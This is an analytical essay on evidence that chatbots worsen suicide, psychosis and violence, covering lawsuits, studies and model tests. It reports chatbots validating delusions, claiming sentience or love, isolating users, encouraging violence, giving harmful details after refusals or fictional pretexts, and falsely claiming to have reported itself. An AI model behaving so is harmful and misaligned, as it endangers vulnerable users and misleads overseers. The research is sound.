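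If California law governs, showing that the victims could be identified beforehand may be a bigger obstacle for the families. In Thompson v. County of Alameda (1980), officials released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood, and within a day he killed one. The California Supreme Court refused to require a warning because the threat did not single anybody out. Nothing published so far shows that Jesse Van Rootselaar told ChatGPT whom she would attack.

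The families do have one advantage over Joshi, because OpenAI's staff had discussed calling the police about Van Rootselaar. That largely removes the argument that nobody could have noticed her. *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that survivors accuse the company of making a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities.

Even if a court finds a duty, the families must show that a warning would probably have prevented the attack. Tarasoff is a difficult precedent for them, because the police in that case received a warning but still released the man. The Canadian police already knew Van Rootselaar, and the families would need evidence of what officers would have done with the extra information.

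OpenAI has been asking the court to dismiss these suits since September, according to *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026). In a less redacted version of its argument, made public on 7 December, the company says that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. It also says that she complained about the newer models in autumn 2025 and announced that she would use other AI tools. *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (IT之家, 2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, reports the company's further claim that she then cut her use of ChatGPT by more than 90 per cent.

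A fall of 90 per cent in the months before the attack would be good evidence for OpenAI on cause in fact, though she could still have used advice she already had. The 1,800 refusals on her accounts suggest that ChatGPT often did not give her what she wanted, but so many for one person also look like a warning that the company could have noticed.

### What would count as proof?

Both sides need the complete chat logs, because only those can show whether the Raines and the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs quoted selectively, as OpenAI claims. OpenAI nevertheless asked the federal court to keep the quoted passages from Van Rootselaar's chats out of public view, citing privacy, the police investigation and a federal law on disclosing electronic communications. Judge Jacqueline Corley allowed only narrow redactions. She noted that neither the Canadian police nor the provincial authorities had asked for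 secrecy, IT之家 reports.

Even complete logs can't show what the user would have done after a different reply, so lawyers turn to psychiatrists, who can reconstruct a dead person's state of mind from medical records, messages and interviews with relatives. The psychiatrist has to explain why this chatbot probably changed the outcome for this person, not just that chatbots can make suicidal people worse. The other side will hire its own expert, and a judge may exclude an opinion that isn't based on a reliable method.

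The families also have to show that a specific safer design would have changed the outcome. The Raines point out that ChatGPT refuses to reproduce copyrighted books, so OpenAI could evidently have made it refuse more firmly in conversations about suicide. This is good evidence that the safeguard was feasible, but not that it would have saved Adam, since he might have turned to the other AI service that OpenAI says he used.

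An engineer could feed Adam's messages to a version of the model with stricter rules and compare the replies. The comparison would be most useful for the first reply that differed. Adam might have answered that reply differently, and his remaining messages would no longer belong to the same conversation.

A missing warning raises a similar problem. The Shamblins say that proper warnings would have made Zane more sceptical of ChatGPT and led him to seek help, but he cannot testify to that. Megan Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son Sewell off Character.AI if she had known the danger, and she could testify to that under oath. A defence lawyer would have asked her about the phone she took away from him, which he found again.

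McGuireWoods reports that, according to Zane Shamblin's parents, ChatGPT displayed a message about handing him over to a human but never connected him to one. If that is true, their suit allows a more definite comparison, because the safer design is the one the message described, with a real person joining the conversation while Zane was still writing. His parents would then have to show that this person could probably have kept him talking or sent someone to the lake in time.

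## Can research tell whether chatbots raise the risk?

An expert witness for the Shamblins could only give an opinion about one man. To find out whether chatbots make suicide, violence or psychosis more common, researchers need the base rate, which is how often each occurs regardless of the suspected cause.

### How many users would die anyway?

The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or about 14,000 a week. Suppose a tenth of those people used a particular chatbot. Then about 1,400 of its users would die by suicide each week even if it had no effect on anyone. If it raised their risk by 5 per cent, another 70 would die each week.

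OpenAI reports that ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, nearly 15 per cent of the world's population, so an estimate of a tenth is now too low. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points out that the company may count people with several accounts or devices more than once. If users die by suicide at the same rate as everyone else, about 2,000 die this way each week, and a 5 per cent rise would add about 100 deaths. The true rate among users could be higher, because distressed people may be more likely to confide in a chatbot. It could also be lower, because 73 per cent of suicides happen in low- and middle-income countries, where fewer people may use ChatGPT.

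With 2,000 deaths a week, the 36 cases that Chung and colleagues found in the press are almost no evidence of the average effect. Even if a chatbot influenced nobody, thousands of its users would still die, and some of their phones would contain long conversations about suicide. Such conversations may be common among teenagers. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) cites a national survey in which a quarter of almost 11,000 people aged 13 to 17 had used chatbots for mental health support. If so, we would expect at least a quarter of the teenagers who die by suicide there to have done the same, whatever the chatbot told them.

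A short list of cases doesn't prove that chatbots are safe either. If ChatGPT caused an extra 100 suicides a week, that would be more than 5,000 a year, and most would be hard to tell apart from other suicides, since few relatives read the chats and fewer contact a lawyer. If it instead prevented 100 a week, some of the 1,900 users who still died each week would have received appalling replies, and nobody would compile a list of the people it had saved. ChatGPT could also cause some suicides and prevent more, which would make its average effect good but would not excuse the replies Adam Raine received.

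Suicide statistics can't show whether chatbots raise the risk of suicide. An extra 5,000 deaths a year would add only about 0.7 per cent to the world total. WHO's estimates for 2019 and 2021 differed by 24,000 (703,000 and 727,000), and ChatGPT did not exist in either year.

A trial that counted suicides would have to be impractically large. At about 9 suicides per 100,000 people a year, researchers would need some 70 million people in each of two groups to have a good chance of detecting a 5 per cent difference within a year. Detecting even a doubling of the risk would take about 260,000 people in each group. Researchers therefore study more common outcomes, such as loneliness, signs of distress in chats or visits to a psychiatrist, but these may not rise and fall with suicide.

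### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI can observe far more distressed people than any clinic. The table gives the weekly shares of users reported in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) and the number of people they imply. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. The last column applies the same shares to 1.2 billion users, assuming that the mix of users and their problems has not changed since.

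| Possible sign in a given week | Share of users | People, out of 800 million | People, out of 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

To get these figures, OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of worrying conversations, had outside specialists review its definitions, and used a detection system to find matches in users' real conversations. The suicide figure covers only explicit signs. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05 per cent of all messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. One person can appear in several rows, so adding the rows together would count some people more than once.

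The company warned that small differences in measurement could change the results a lot. It has to accept some false alarms for its detection system to catch enough real cases, as with a medical test for a rare disease. The announcement gives no error rate, which is a serious gap because if the system wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, the false alarms would exceed the whole estimate for psychosis and mania. The system will also miss people who hide their intentions or never mention them.

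Suppose the suicide estimate is roughly right. WHO's *Suicide prevention* estimates about 20 attempts for every death, or 280,000 a week worldwide. If ChatGPT users were typical of the population, they would have made about 28,000 of those weekly attempts in late 2025. Even if OpenAI had detected explicit signs from every user who made an attempt, only about one in 40 of the people showing such signs would have made one that week, and about one in 860 would have died. An explicit sign is therefore a good reason to offer help, even though it is a poor basis for predicting what a particular person will do.

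A weekly total also can't show whether the distress or the chatbot use came first. It counts a person once whether they already had a plan when they opened ChatGPT to talk about it or formed one during months of conversation.

In October 2026 OpenAI said that teenagers averaged under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that fewer than 2 per cent used it for more than three hours straight (Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, 2026). The average is reassuring about most teenagers but irrelevant to Adam, who was spending nearly four hours a day. Two per cent of every million teenage users is 20,000 people, and a harm confined to them would hardly affect the average.

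### What psychiatrists have written down

In Denmark, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", including misspellings. They found 181 notes on 126 patients, according to PsyPost's *New research links use of ChatGPT to worsened psychiatric symptoms*. Two of the researchers read the notes independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They identified 38 patients whom chatbot use might have harmed, including 11 whose delusions it might have worsened. Other possible harms included suicidal thoughts and eating disorders, according to Aarhus University's *New research*.

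Nobody asked the 54,000 patients whether they used a chatbot, so the study can't show how risky it was for those who did. Dividing 38 by 126 doesn't give that risk either, because a psychiatrist has more reason to write "ChatGPT" in the notes when it seems to be causing trouble. Østergaard, who suggested in 2023 that chatbots might feed delusions, calls the 38 the tip of the iceberg. He is probably right that the notes miss many cases of harm, but they must also miss many patients who used a chatbot harmlessly or found it useful. He acknowledges that the study does not prove causation, and that mentions of harm rose over time partly because staff had become more aware of the technology.

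Bergson, Vassall and colleagues published the best American study of this kind, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, in October 2026. They searched notes written at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and mid-April 2026. Among 215,712 patients who had received mental health care, they found 73 with a psychotic disorder and a relevant mention of AI. They judged that a chatbot had worsened the psychosis of 28, or 0.013 per cent of all the patients. Another 17 had used AI neutrally, for example to look up recipes, and the remaining 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use.

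Of the 28 people whose psychosis a chatbot seemed to have worsened, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 neutral users. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness. That makes sense, since a person who has just begun to notice strange connections may be looking for someone to explain them. But doctors may also ask more about recent habits during a first episode, and so record more chatbot use.

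Bergson and colleagues also sorted the 28 patients by the role the chatbot seemed to have played. It had amplified existing symptoms in 18 patients and set off new symptoms in only 3 who had previously been healthy. Of the 28, 24 had received outpatient psychiatric treatment before. Jonathan Gavalas's family says he had no history of mental illness. Such cases may exist, but they were rare in the Vanderbilt group, which was itself small.

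Twenty-four of the 28 cases date from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. This is weak evidence against that model, because more than half of the study period came after its release and far more people were using chatbots by then. ChatGPT was the documented product in only 15 of the 28 cases. The researchers say their design cannot establish causation.

The Vanderbilt researchers are less careful when they write that their 0.013 per cent "converges" with OpenAI's estimates of 0.07 per cent of weekly users and 0.01 per cent of messages. There is no reason to expect a share of patients over more than three years to match a share of users in one week, let alone a share of messages. The Danish study is a fairer comparison, because its 11 patients with worse delusions were about 0.02 per cent of the total, close to the Vanderbilt figure, though both searches could have missed most of the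 cases.

### A four-week trial of ChatGPT

In a trial, researchers can randomly assign people to different chatbots so that the groups are alike at the start. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a joint study by MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

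By the end of the trial, participants were slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less with other people. Neither change can be attributed to chatbots, because the trial had no group that went without one. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both.

People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more, even after the researchers allowed for their earlier scores. This finding would matter most if longer use caused these changes, but the researchers didn't assign people to use it for longer, and someone having a bad month may simply talk to a chatbot more. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article on chatbots and mental health, mentions surveys that link heavier use with worse mental health, and the same doubt applies to them.

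The study did randomly assign people to a text group or one of two voice groups. For the same amount of daily use, both voice groups ended up less lonely and less dependent than the text group, but this advantage faded as daily use rose. The differences in loneliness were tiny, at 0.03 to 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4. People in the voice groups also used the chatbot for longer, so comparing the groups at equal use undoes part of the randomisation.

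Participants spent an average of 5.3 minutes a day with ChatGPT, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes. Their average age was 40, and the main outcomes did not include suicidal thoughts or delusions. The trial is decent evidence about light use by adults, but it has little bearing on the four hours Zane Shamblin spent with ChatGPT by the lake.

### Evidence that chatbots help

In a survey by Maples and colleagues at Stanford University, published in 2024, 30 of 1,006 students who used Replika volunteered that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. If even a few of them were right, that is a large benefit that a count of lawsuits would miss.

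Their claims deserve the same scrutiny as a grieving family's. The researchers surveyed current Replika users, which excluded anyone who had quit in disgust or died. People who did not attempt suicide also can't be certain that they would have done so without the app. But survivors know what they were about to do, which relatives of the dead have to infer. WHO notes that many suicides happen impulsively in moments of crisis. A single reply from a chatbot at such a moment could well help or harm.

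Jaswant Singh Chail's Replika companion praised his plan, but the judge accepted that he gave himself up because of what it said about living. Most claims that a chatbot helped or harmed someone have been checked much less thoroughly than those in his case.

In a Dartmouth College trial published in 2025, 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of an eating disorder either used Therabot, a therapy chatbot built on a language model, or joined a waiting list. After four weeks, the symptoms of those using Therabot had improved more. Unlike the trial by MIT and OpenAI, this one had a comparison group without the chatbot. But people on a waiting list know they are getting no treatment, which tends to make the treatment being tested look more effective. The researchers also monitored Therabot's messages, which nobody was doing for most users of ChatGPT.

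Many other treatment chatbots are even less like ChatGPT. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* explains that the original kind follows a decision tree with prepared answers. Such a program can't elaborate on a user's delusion, because its developers wrote all its replies. Its successes show that talking to a machine can help, but they are weak evidence that a general-purpose assistant is safe.

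Clinicians report everyday benefits too. *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, describes patients who practise skills with a chatbot or use it as a nonjudgmental sounding board. Some of the Danish patients used one to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely. Østergaard remains unimpressed by the trials of chatbot therapy so far and wants it tested as rigorously as any other treatment. That standard is fair, but the evidence that chatbots cause psychosis or suicide would not meet it either.

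### The drug-safety scale, applied to one patient

Doctors often have to judge a single case before good studies exist. When a patient falls ill after taking a drug, many drug-safety centres judge whether the drug was the cause using a scale developed by WHO and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC) in Sweden. An assessor asks whether the timing fits, whether an illness or another drug could explain the problem, whether the patient improved after stopping the drug, and whether the problem came back when they took it again. The assessor also considers whether the problem is a specific and recognised effect of such drugs.

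A case is "certain" if it passes on every point. It is "probable" if other causes are unlikely and the patient improved after stopping, and "possible" if the timing fits but something else could also explain the problem. It is "unlikely" if the timing is improbable and other explanations are plausible.

Drug-safety centres did not design the scale for chatbots, but it can be tried on one published case because the patient stopped using the chatbot, resumed and fell ill again. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional with depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, but no earlier psychosis. After about 36 hours without sleep, she asked GPT-4o whether her dead brother, a software engineer, had left behind an AI version of himself. ChatGPT first warned that it could not replace him. Over a second sleepless night,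 it told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and that she was not crazy. Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, convinced that she could communicate with him.

The timing fits, but she was already wondering about a digital brother when she asked the question, so the idea did not originally come from ChatGPT.

Her delusions have many other potential explanations, which are enough to keep the case at "possible". She had hardly slept, was taking a prescription stimulant and described herself as prone to magical thinking. Live Science's *A woman experienced delusions of communicating with her dead brother* quotes an outside psychiatrist, Amandeep Jutla, who thought the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause.

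She recovered within a week in hospital, but her doctors had also given her antipsychotics and stopped the stimulant. After her discharge she went back to ChatGPT, and three months later the delusions returned. When symptoms return after a patient resumes a drug, that is strong evidence that the drug caused them, provided little else has changed. But she had also stopped the antipsychotic, restarted the stimulant and lost sleep while travelling. She was by then using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and Pierre and colleagues say the second set of delusions arose largely without ChatGPT's encouragement. The relapse therefore points to the stimulant and the lost sleep at least as much as to the chatbot.

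By these rules, the case is "possible". Pierre and colleagues, who read her chats, go further, concluding that the first time, ChatGPT "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role". The two judgements are compatible because the scale doesn't take account of the chat log, which is the best evidence in the case. A tablet leaves no record of how it caused a rash, but the log shows each step by which the conversation moved from a question about a dead brother to a locked door waiting for her knock. It can't show whether she would have reached the same point that night without ChatGPT.

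The scale also counts illness as an alternative explanation. With chatbots, people usually suspect that the product and the illness worked together, as in the 18 Vanderbilt cases of amplified symptoms. Nearly all of those cases would be rated "possible", as would a great many coincidences.

A chatbot's replies also depend on what the user types, so exposure to them isn't fixed like a drug dose. The woman told ChatGPT to use "magical realism energy" and kept pressing it, so she helped shape the replies that may have harmed her. After a suicide, researchers can't observe whether the person improves once they stop using the chatbot. The scale would seldom rate a chatbot as more than a "possible" cause of a death, even if it had been decisive.

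Other published cases are no easier to grade. Aquilina's patient, a 13-year-old girl, had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot, including replies suggesting that she had supernatural powers. But she also had a fever and total insomnia, so doctors had to look for a physical illness. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (2026), the clinicians considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors, not the primary cause. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, concludes that reports like these can suggest how chatbots might reinforce delusions but cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

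### Reconstructing a suicide

Researchers can study suicides using a method called the psychological autopsy, in which they reconstruct the person's last weeks from interviews, medical records and messages. In the better studies, they do the same for a comparison group, such as living people of the same age and sex, because almost everyone has had an argument or a disappointment in the past month that would look significant if they had died.

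Interviews can miss part of a crisis when the person confided mainly in a chatbot. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes how Sophie Rottenberg hid her suicidal thoughts from her best friend and her therapist. An investigator who relied on interviews might have missed the part of her crisis that came before she told her parents.

A good study of chatbots would need chat logs from both people who died and equally ill people who lived. If those who died had received more replies that praised death or discouraged them from seeking help, that would be much better evidence than any list of cases. But it would be hard to find people who were equally ill, and a chatbot's replies may become darker because the user is getting worse.

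A company could avoid that problem by randomly assigning users to one of two versions of a safeguard and comparing how many later showed explicit signs of suicidal planning. Because OpenAI finds such signs in 15 of every 10,000 users each week, about 4 million people in each group, a small fraction of ChatGPT's users, would be enough to detect a 5 per cent difference within a week. But the company would have to measure more than the signs it detects itself, because a version that only taught people to stop mentioning suicide would appear to have worked.

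## Which chatbot behaviours recur?

A company running such a trial would have to decide which replies its safeguard should prevent. The cases point to seven things that chatbots or their makers did, or failed to do, that may have made matters worse. Repeated crisis referrals should be considered alongside these because they were meant to help but often changed nothing.

The comparison below covers the cases of Sewell Setzer, Adam Raine, Zane Shamblin, Stein-Erik Soelberg and Jonathan Gavalas, and the attacks at Florida State University and in Tumbler Ridge. A behaviour is "documented" if people with no stake in the lawsuit have seen the messages, or if the side it embarrasses has confirmed it. It is "alleged" if the claim comes only from one side or an unconfirmed leak. "Absent" means no published account mentions the behaviour, though it may still have happened.

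### The behaviours, with examples

A chatbot validates despair or a false belief by treating it as reasonable. Allan Brooks, a Canadian who is suing OpenAI, came to believe that he had discovered a new layer of mathematics. When he wondered whether his ideas sounded delusional, ChatGPT replied "Not even remotely", according to the Social Media Victims Law Center, which represents him. Telling suicidal people that their plan makes sense also counts as validation, because it endorses the plan. Sympathy alone, such as saying that their pain sounds unbearable, doesn't count and can help them. Validation is the most widespread behaviour on the list, documented in three of the seven cases and alleged in three more.

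Some chatbots claim to understand the user as nobody else does, or discourage contact with other people. This behaviour is documented in Adam's case and alleged in four others. When friends and relatives of Hannah Madden, another plaintiff, had the police check on her, ChatGPT allegedly told her she didn't have to let them in, which may have been sound legal advice but also kept out the people who were worried about her.

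A chatbot may also claim to be conscious or in love. Joe Ceccanti's lawyers say that ChatGPT answered him as a sentient being named SEL. Of the seven cases, only Sewell's includes a documented declaration of love, and the complaint cites a police report for the last exchange. Zane's and Jonathan's families allege similar declarations. Sewell had chosen a romantic character, Daenerys, so such a declaration was part of what the product offered, whereas Zane had started using his chatbot as a study aid.

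Accepting a fictional pretext means answering a dangerous request because the user says it is for a story, as DeepSeek's chatbot did for Tristan Roberts. Supplying information after a refusal is broader, since the user may succeed with any excuse or by simply persisting; Amaurie Lacey succeeded by giving an innocent practical reason. Both behaviours are documented in Adam's case, and OpenAI nearly concedes this when it complains that he got around its safeguards. Both are also alleged in the Tumbler Ridge case.

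In the published Florida State chats, the user did not have to get around any refusals. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) repeats an allegation that Phoenix Ikner asked how many deaths would bring a school attack national attention. ChatGPT allegedly explained what else attracts coverage.

Safeguards weaken with length if a chatbot handles a message carefully at the start of a conversation but carelessly after hours or weeks. This behaviour is documented in none of the seven cases and alleged only in Adam's, perhaps because one can seldom tell from a log whether the chatbot became less careful because of the conversation's length or because of a change to the product. In Alice Carrier's chats, for example, ChatGPT allegedly went from early caution to agreeing that this might be the end, but OpenAI was also changing the product during those months.

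Flags that lead to no action are a failure of the company more than of the model. OpenAI has confirmed that it flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's account, closed it and warned nobody. The families of Adam and Jonathan allege that flags on their accounts led to no action. When Brooks asked ChatGPT to report its own conduct to OpenAI's safety staff, it told him that it had, although it had no means of contacting them.

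In two documented cases, chatbots repeatedly referred users to crisis services, but the referrals did not change the course of the conversation. Adam's father saw repeated helpline messages, and Gemini gave Jonathan a hotline and then returned to the story. In the Tumbler Ridge litigation, only OpenAI reports such referrals.

| Behaviour | Setzer | Raine | Shamblin | Soelberg | Gavalas | Florida State | Tumbler Ridge |
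|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validating despair or false beliefs | Alleged | Documented | Alleged | Documented | Documented | Alleged | Absent |
| Claiming unique understanding or discouraging contact | Alleged | Documented | Alleged | Alleged | Alleged | Absent | Absent |
| Claiming to be conscious or in love | Documented | Absent | Alleged | Absent | Alleged | Absent | Absent |
| Accepting a fictional pretext | Absent | Documented | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Alleged |
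| Supplying information after a refusal | Absent | Documented | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Alleged |
| Weakening safeguards in long conversations | Absent | Alleged | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Flags that led to no action or warning | Absent | Alleged | Absent | Absent | Alleged | Absent | Documented |
| Repeated referrals without effect | Absent | Documented | Absent | Absent | Documented | Absent | Alleged |

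Some cells in the table were hard to classify. Validation counts as documented in Jonathan's case because reporters who read the transcripts saw Gemini resume the scenario after its reminders. Gemini's declarations of love count only as alleged because the published check doesn't cover their wording.

The two attacks have little in common with the other five cases. Nobody has reported that ChatGPT professed love to either attacker or told them to avoid their families. The accusations about the attacks mostly concern information and warnings, so a safeguard against emotional dependence would probably have made little difference.

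### What the excerpts leave out

This table can show that a behaviour occurs, but not how often, because lawyers chose most of the messages behind it and nobody publishes the same chatbots' harmless conversations.

Accounts of a case can become more selective with each retelling. Florida's complaint states that ChatGPT "never refused to participate in Adam's discussions", and its passage on his chats mentions no crisis referral. It quotes ChatGPT's reply from his last night but omits the line in which ChatGPT asked him to talk first.

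Companies also disclose evidence selectively. OpenAI's count of ChatGPT's refusals in the Tumbler Ridge case does not show what the chatbot's other replies contained. Plaintiffs' lawyers have little reason to quote a sensible warning, so the table probably understates how many of these users received referrals.

The cases may also look more alike than they are, because a lawyer who has read the Raine complaint knows what to search for in the next client's log and may stop looking after finding it.

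### Counting behaviours in whole logs

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by reading everything a user and a chatbot wrote. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyses 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people who had suffered psychological harm that they or their families linked to chatbot use. The researchers defined 28 behaviours by users and chatbots, and had one of Google's models look for each of them in every message. The model's judgements matched the human majority in 77.9 per cent of the 560 cases checked by hand.

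Most chatbot messages showed signs of sycophancy, though the paper gives the share as more than 70 per cent in one place and more than 80 per cent in another. Chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5 per cent of their messages and presented themselves as sentient in 21.2 per cent. One wrote, "I believe in you, with every ounce of my soul." After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience.

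Conversations also lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. Declarations of love may keep people talking, but people who are falling in love tend to talk for longer anyway, and the study can't separate these two explanations.

Two researchers checked every message the model had marked as suicidal or violent, and confirmed 69 in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4 per cent of these cases, and encouraged or assisted it in 9.9 per cent. In response to 82 messages about violence towards others, it discouraged the user in only 16.7 per cent of cases. The paper reports that the chatbot encouraged violence in a third of cases in its summary, but gives 17 per cent elsewhere. Even at the lower figure, encouragement was about as common as discouragement.

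These percentages describe 19 people who had been harmed. The researchers left out logs without signs of delusion, and some participants had already appeared in news stories, so the study partly overlaps with the publicised cases. It also has no comparison group of unharmed users. But chatbots are sycophantic towards other users too. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a comparison in which 11 models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did, including when users described deceiving others.

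### Tests with a few questions

Tests solve the selection problem differently, by giving every chatbot the same messages. Ryan McBain and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, asked several models 30 hypothetical questions about suicide, at different levels of risk. According to Peart and colleagues' summary, the models consistently avoided direct answers to high-risk questions but did not become more cautious as the risk increased. Many of Adam's early questions would have fallen between the obviously harmless and the obviously dangerous, where caution matters and a flat refusal may not help.

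The Stanford-led study *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses* (2025) examined whether models such as GPT-4o could replace therapists by giving them short scenarios of common mental health symptoms. In one, a user who had just lost a job asked a factual question that ought to alarm a therapist. On average, the models responded inappropriately at least 20 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for 16 human therapists given the same tasks. Perfection is the wrong standard, since the therapists also made mistakes, but a failure rate about three times as high is hard to excuse in a product that so many people use for support.

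Newer models don't always do better on such tests. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) found that GPT-5 gave harmful replies to 12 per cent of prompts on suicide and self-harm, GPT-5.1 to 44 per cent and GPT-5.2 to 29 per cent. Ash, an app built for therapy, gave harmful replies 0.4 per cent of the time.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN ran a similar test for violence. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, they posed as 13-year-old boys and tested ten chatbots on 18 scenarios in November and December 2025. Each conversation had two messages suggesting an interest in violence and then two requests for help, and the test covered 720 replies in total, Gizmodo reports. Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their replies. Perplexity helped in all of its replies and Meta AI in 97 per cent, while Claude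 discouraged the user in 76 per cent, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals.

Some of this help was trivial. One sample request was for a map of a school, which any search engine would provide. The test mostly measured whether a chatbot would connect an innocent-looking request with the two messages before it, which was also the problem in the Florida State chats. By contrast, no inference was needed in an exchange quoted in beSpacific's *Killer Apps*, in which DeepSeek wished a would-be attacker a "Happy (and safe) shooting!"

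Snapchat's My AI refused most of the time, although Gizmodo describes it as only a wrapper around ChatGPT, one of the eight chatbots that usually helped. If Gizmodo is right, the instructions and filters a company adds to a model can matter as much as the model itself.

Tests of two or four messages can't show what happens over weeks. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of 26 models, cites earlier research in which most humanlike behaviours first appeared after several exchanges. Several teams therefore tested longer conversations in 2026.

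### Do newer models still feed delusions?

Some of the researchers who had studied the chat logs of harmed users later used them to test a newer model. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses 589 passages of up to 20 messages, drawn from 18 users. The newer model wrote its own reply to each user message, and another model scored those replies.

When researchers gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 the same passages from the original logs, GPT-4o showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief or claiming to be conscious, in 50.3 per cent of the scored replies. For GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, the figure was 15.6 per cent, a big improvement. The rate in the original logs was 86.2 per cent, but comparing GPT-5.4 with that figure exaggerates the progress, because the researchers had picked passages in which the original chatbot behaved badly. GPT-5.4 also discouraged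 harm in 63.2 per cent of the relevant replies, up from 25.0 per cent in the original logs, and hardly ever assisted it.

Other companies' models had improved less. A version of xAI's Grok 4.20 scored only 16 points below the original logs for delusional behaviour, and it expressed a personal bond with the user in more than half of the replies scored for such bonds. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.1 per cent for delusional behaviour. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed personal bonds at a rate of 27.0 per cent, compared with 13.6 per cent for Anthropic's smaller Haiku 4.5. Every model showed these behaviours to some extent.

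The study also provides the best evidence that safeguards weaken as conversations grow, because it varied how much history the model received. When the model received 350 more earlier messages, the rate at which it failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent. Adam's and Zane's chat histories were far longer than that. OpenAI had admitted this weakness in August 2025, so the problem has outlasted at least one generation of models.

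In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) tested how soon chatbots respond to signs of mental illness. In late 2025 they sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day, from a stressed, isolated man who slowly becomes psychotic. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, never treated his ideas as a possible illness. GPT-4o did so on day 22. Two versions of GPT-5.1 did so within two weeks and comforted him, but never suggested he take a break from the chatbot. Claude Haiku 4.5 told him to stop on day 3, which the researchers consider premature.

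Each model had only one such conversation, so another run might have produced different dates. But the GPT-5.1 result still shows that a chatbot can recognise a delusion and remain at the centre of it.

### Distress in passing remarks

People often reveal distress in passing while asking for something else. Peart and colleagues worked with three mental health support workers in London to write a conversation about everyday tasks, such as deciding what to cook. It included five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, such as "sorry slow, not sleeping well". The signs either all appeared in the last message or were spread over 21 messages. The support workers decided how strongly a chatbot should respond, and the researchers ran more than 7,400 conversations with six models in June and July 2026.

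| Model | Met the standard, signs together | Met the standard, signs spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

GPT-5.5 still suggested some kind of support in 71 per cent of the conversations with scattered signs, but usually too weakly to meet the support workers' demanding standard. The workers hardly lowered their expectations when the signs were scattered, so the drop looks like a real fault in the models.

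A Claude model graded the replies and scored Claude models highest, so its grades needed checking. One of the researchers scored 80 replies without knowing how the signs had been presented, and agreed with the grader very closely. The test used the models without the hidden instructions, filters and memory that a consumer app adds, so ChatGPT may do better or worse than GPT-5.5 did.

### After the user turns down help

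Current chatbots almost always give a crisis referral when someone openly says they are suicidal. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 of them in September 2026, again without the apps' own instructions. In all 2,550 conversations the chatbot recommended outside help, nearly always in its first reply. The simulated user then turned down the suggestion, up to ten times, with lines such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you."

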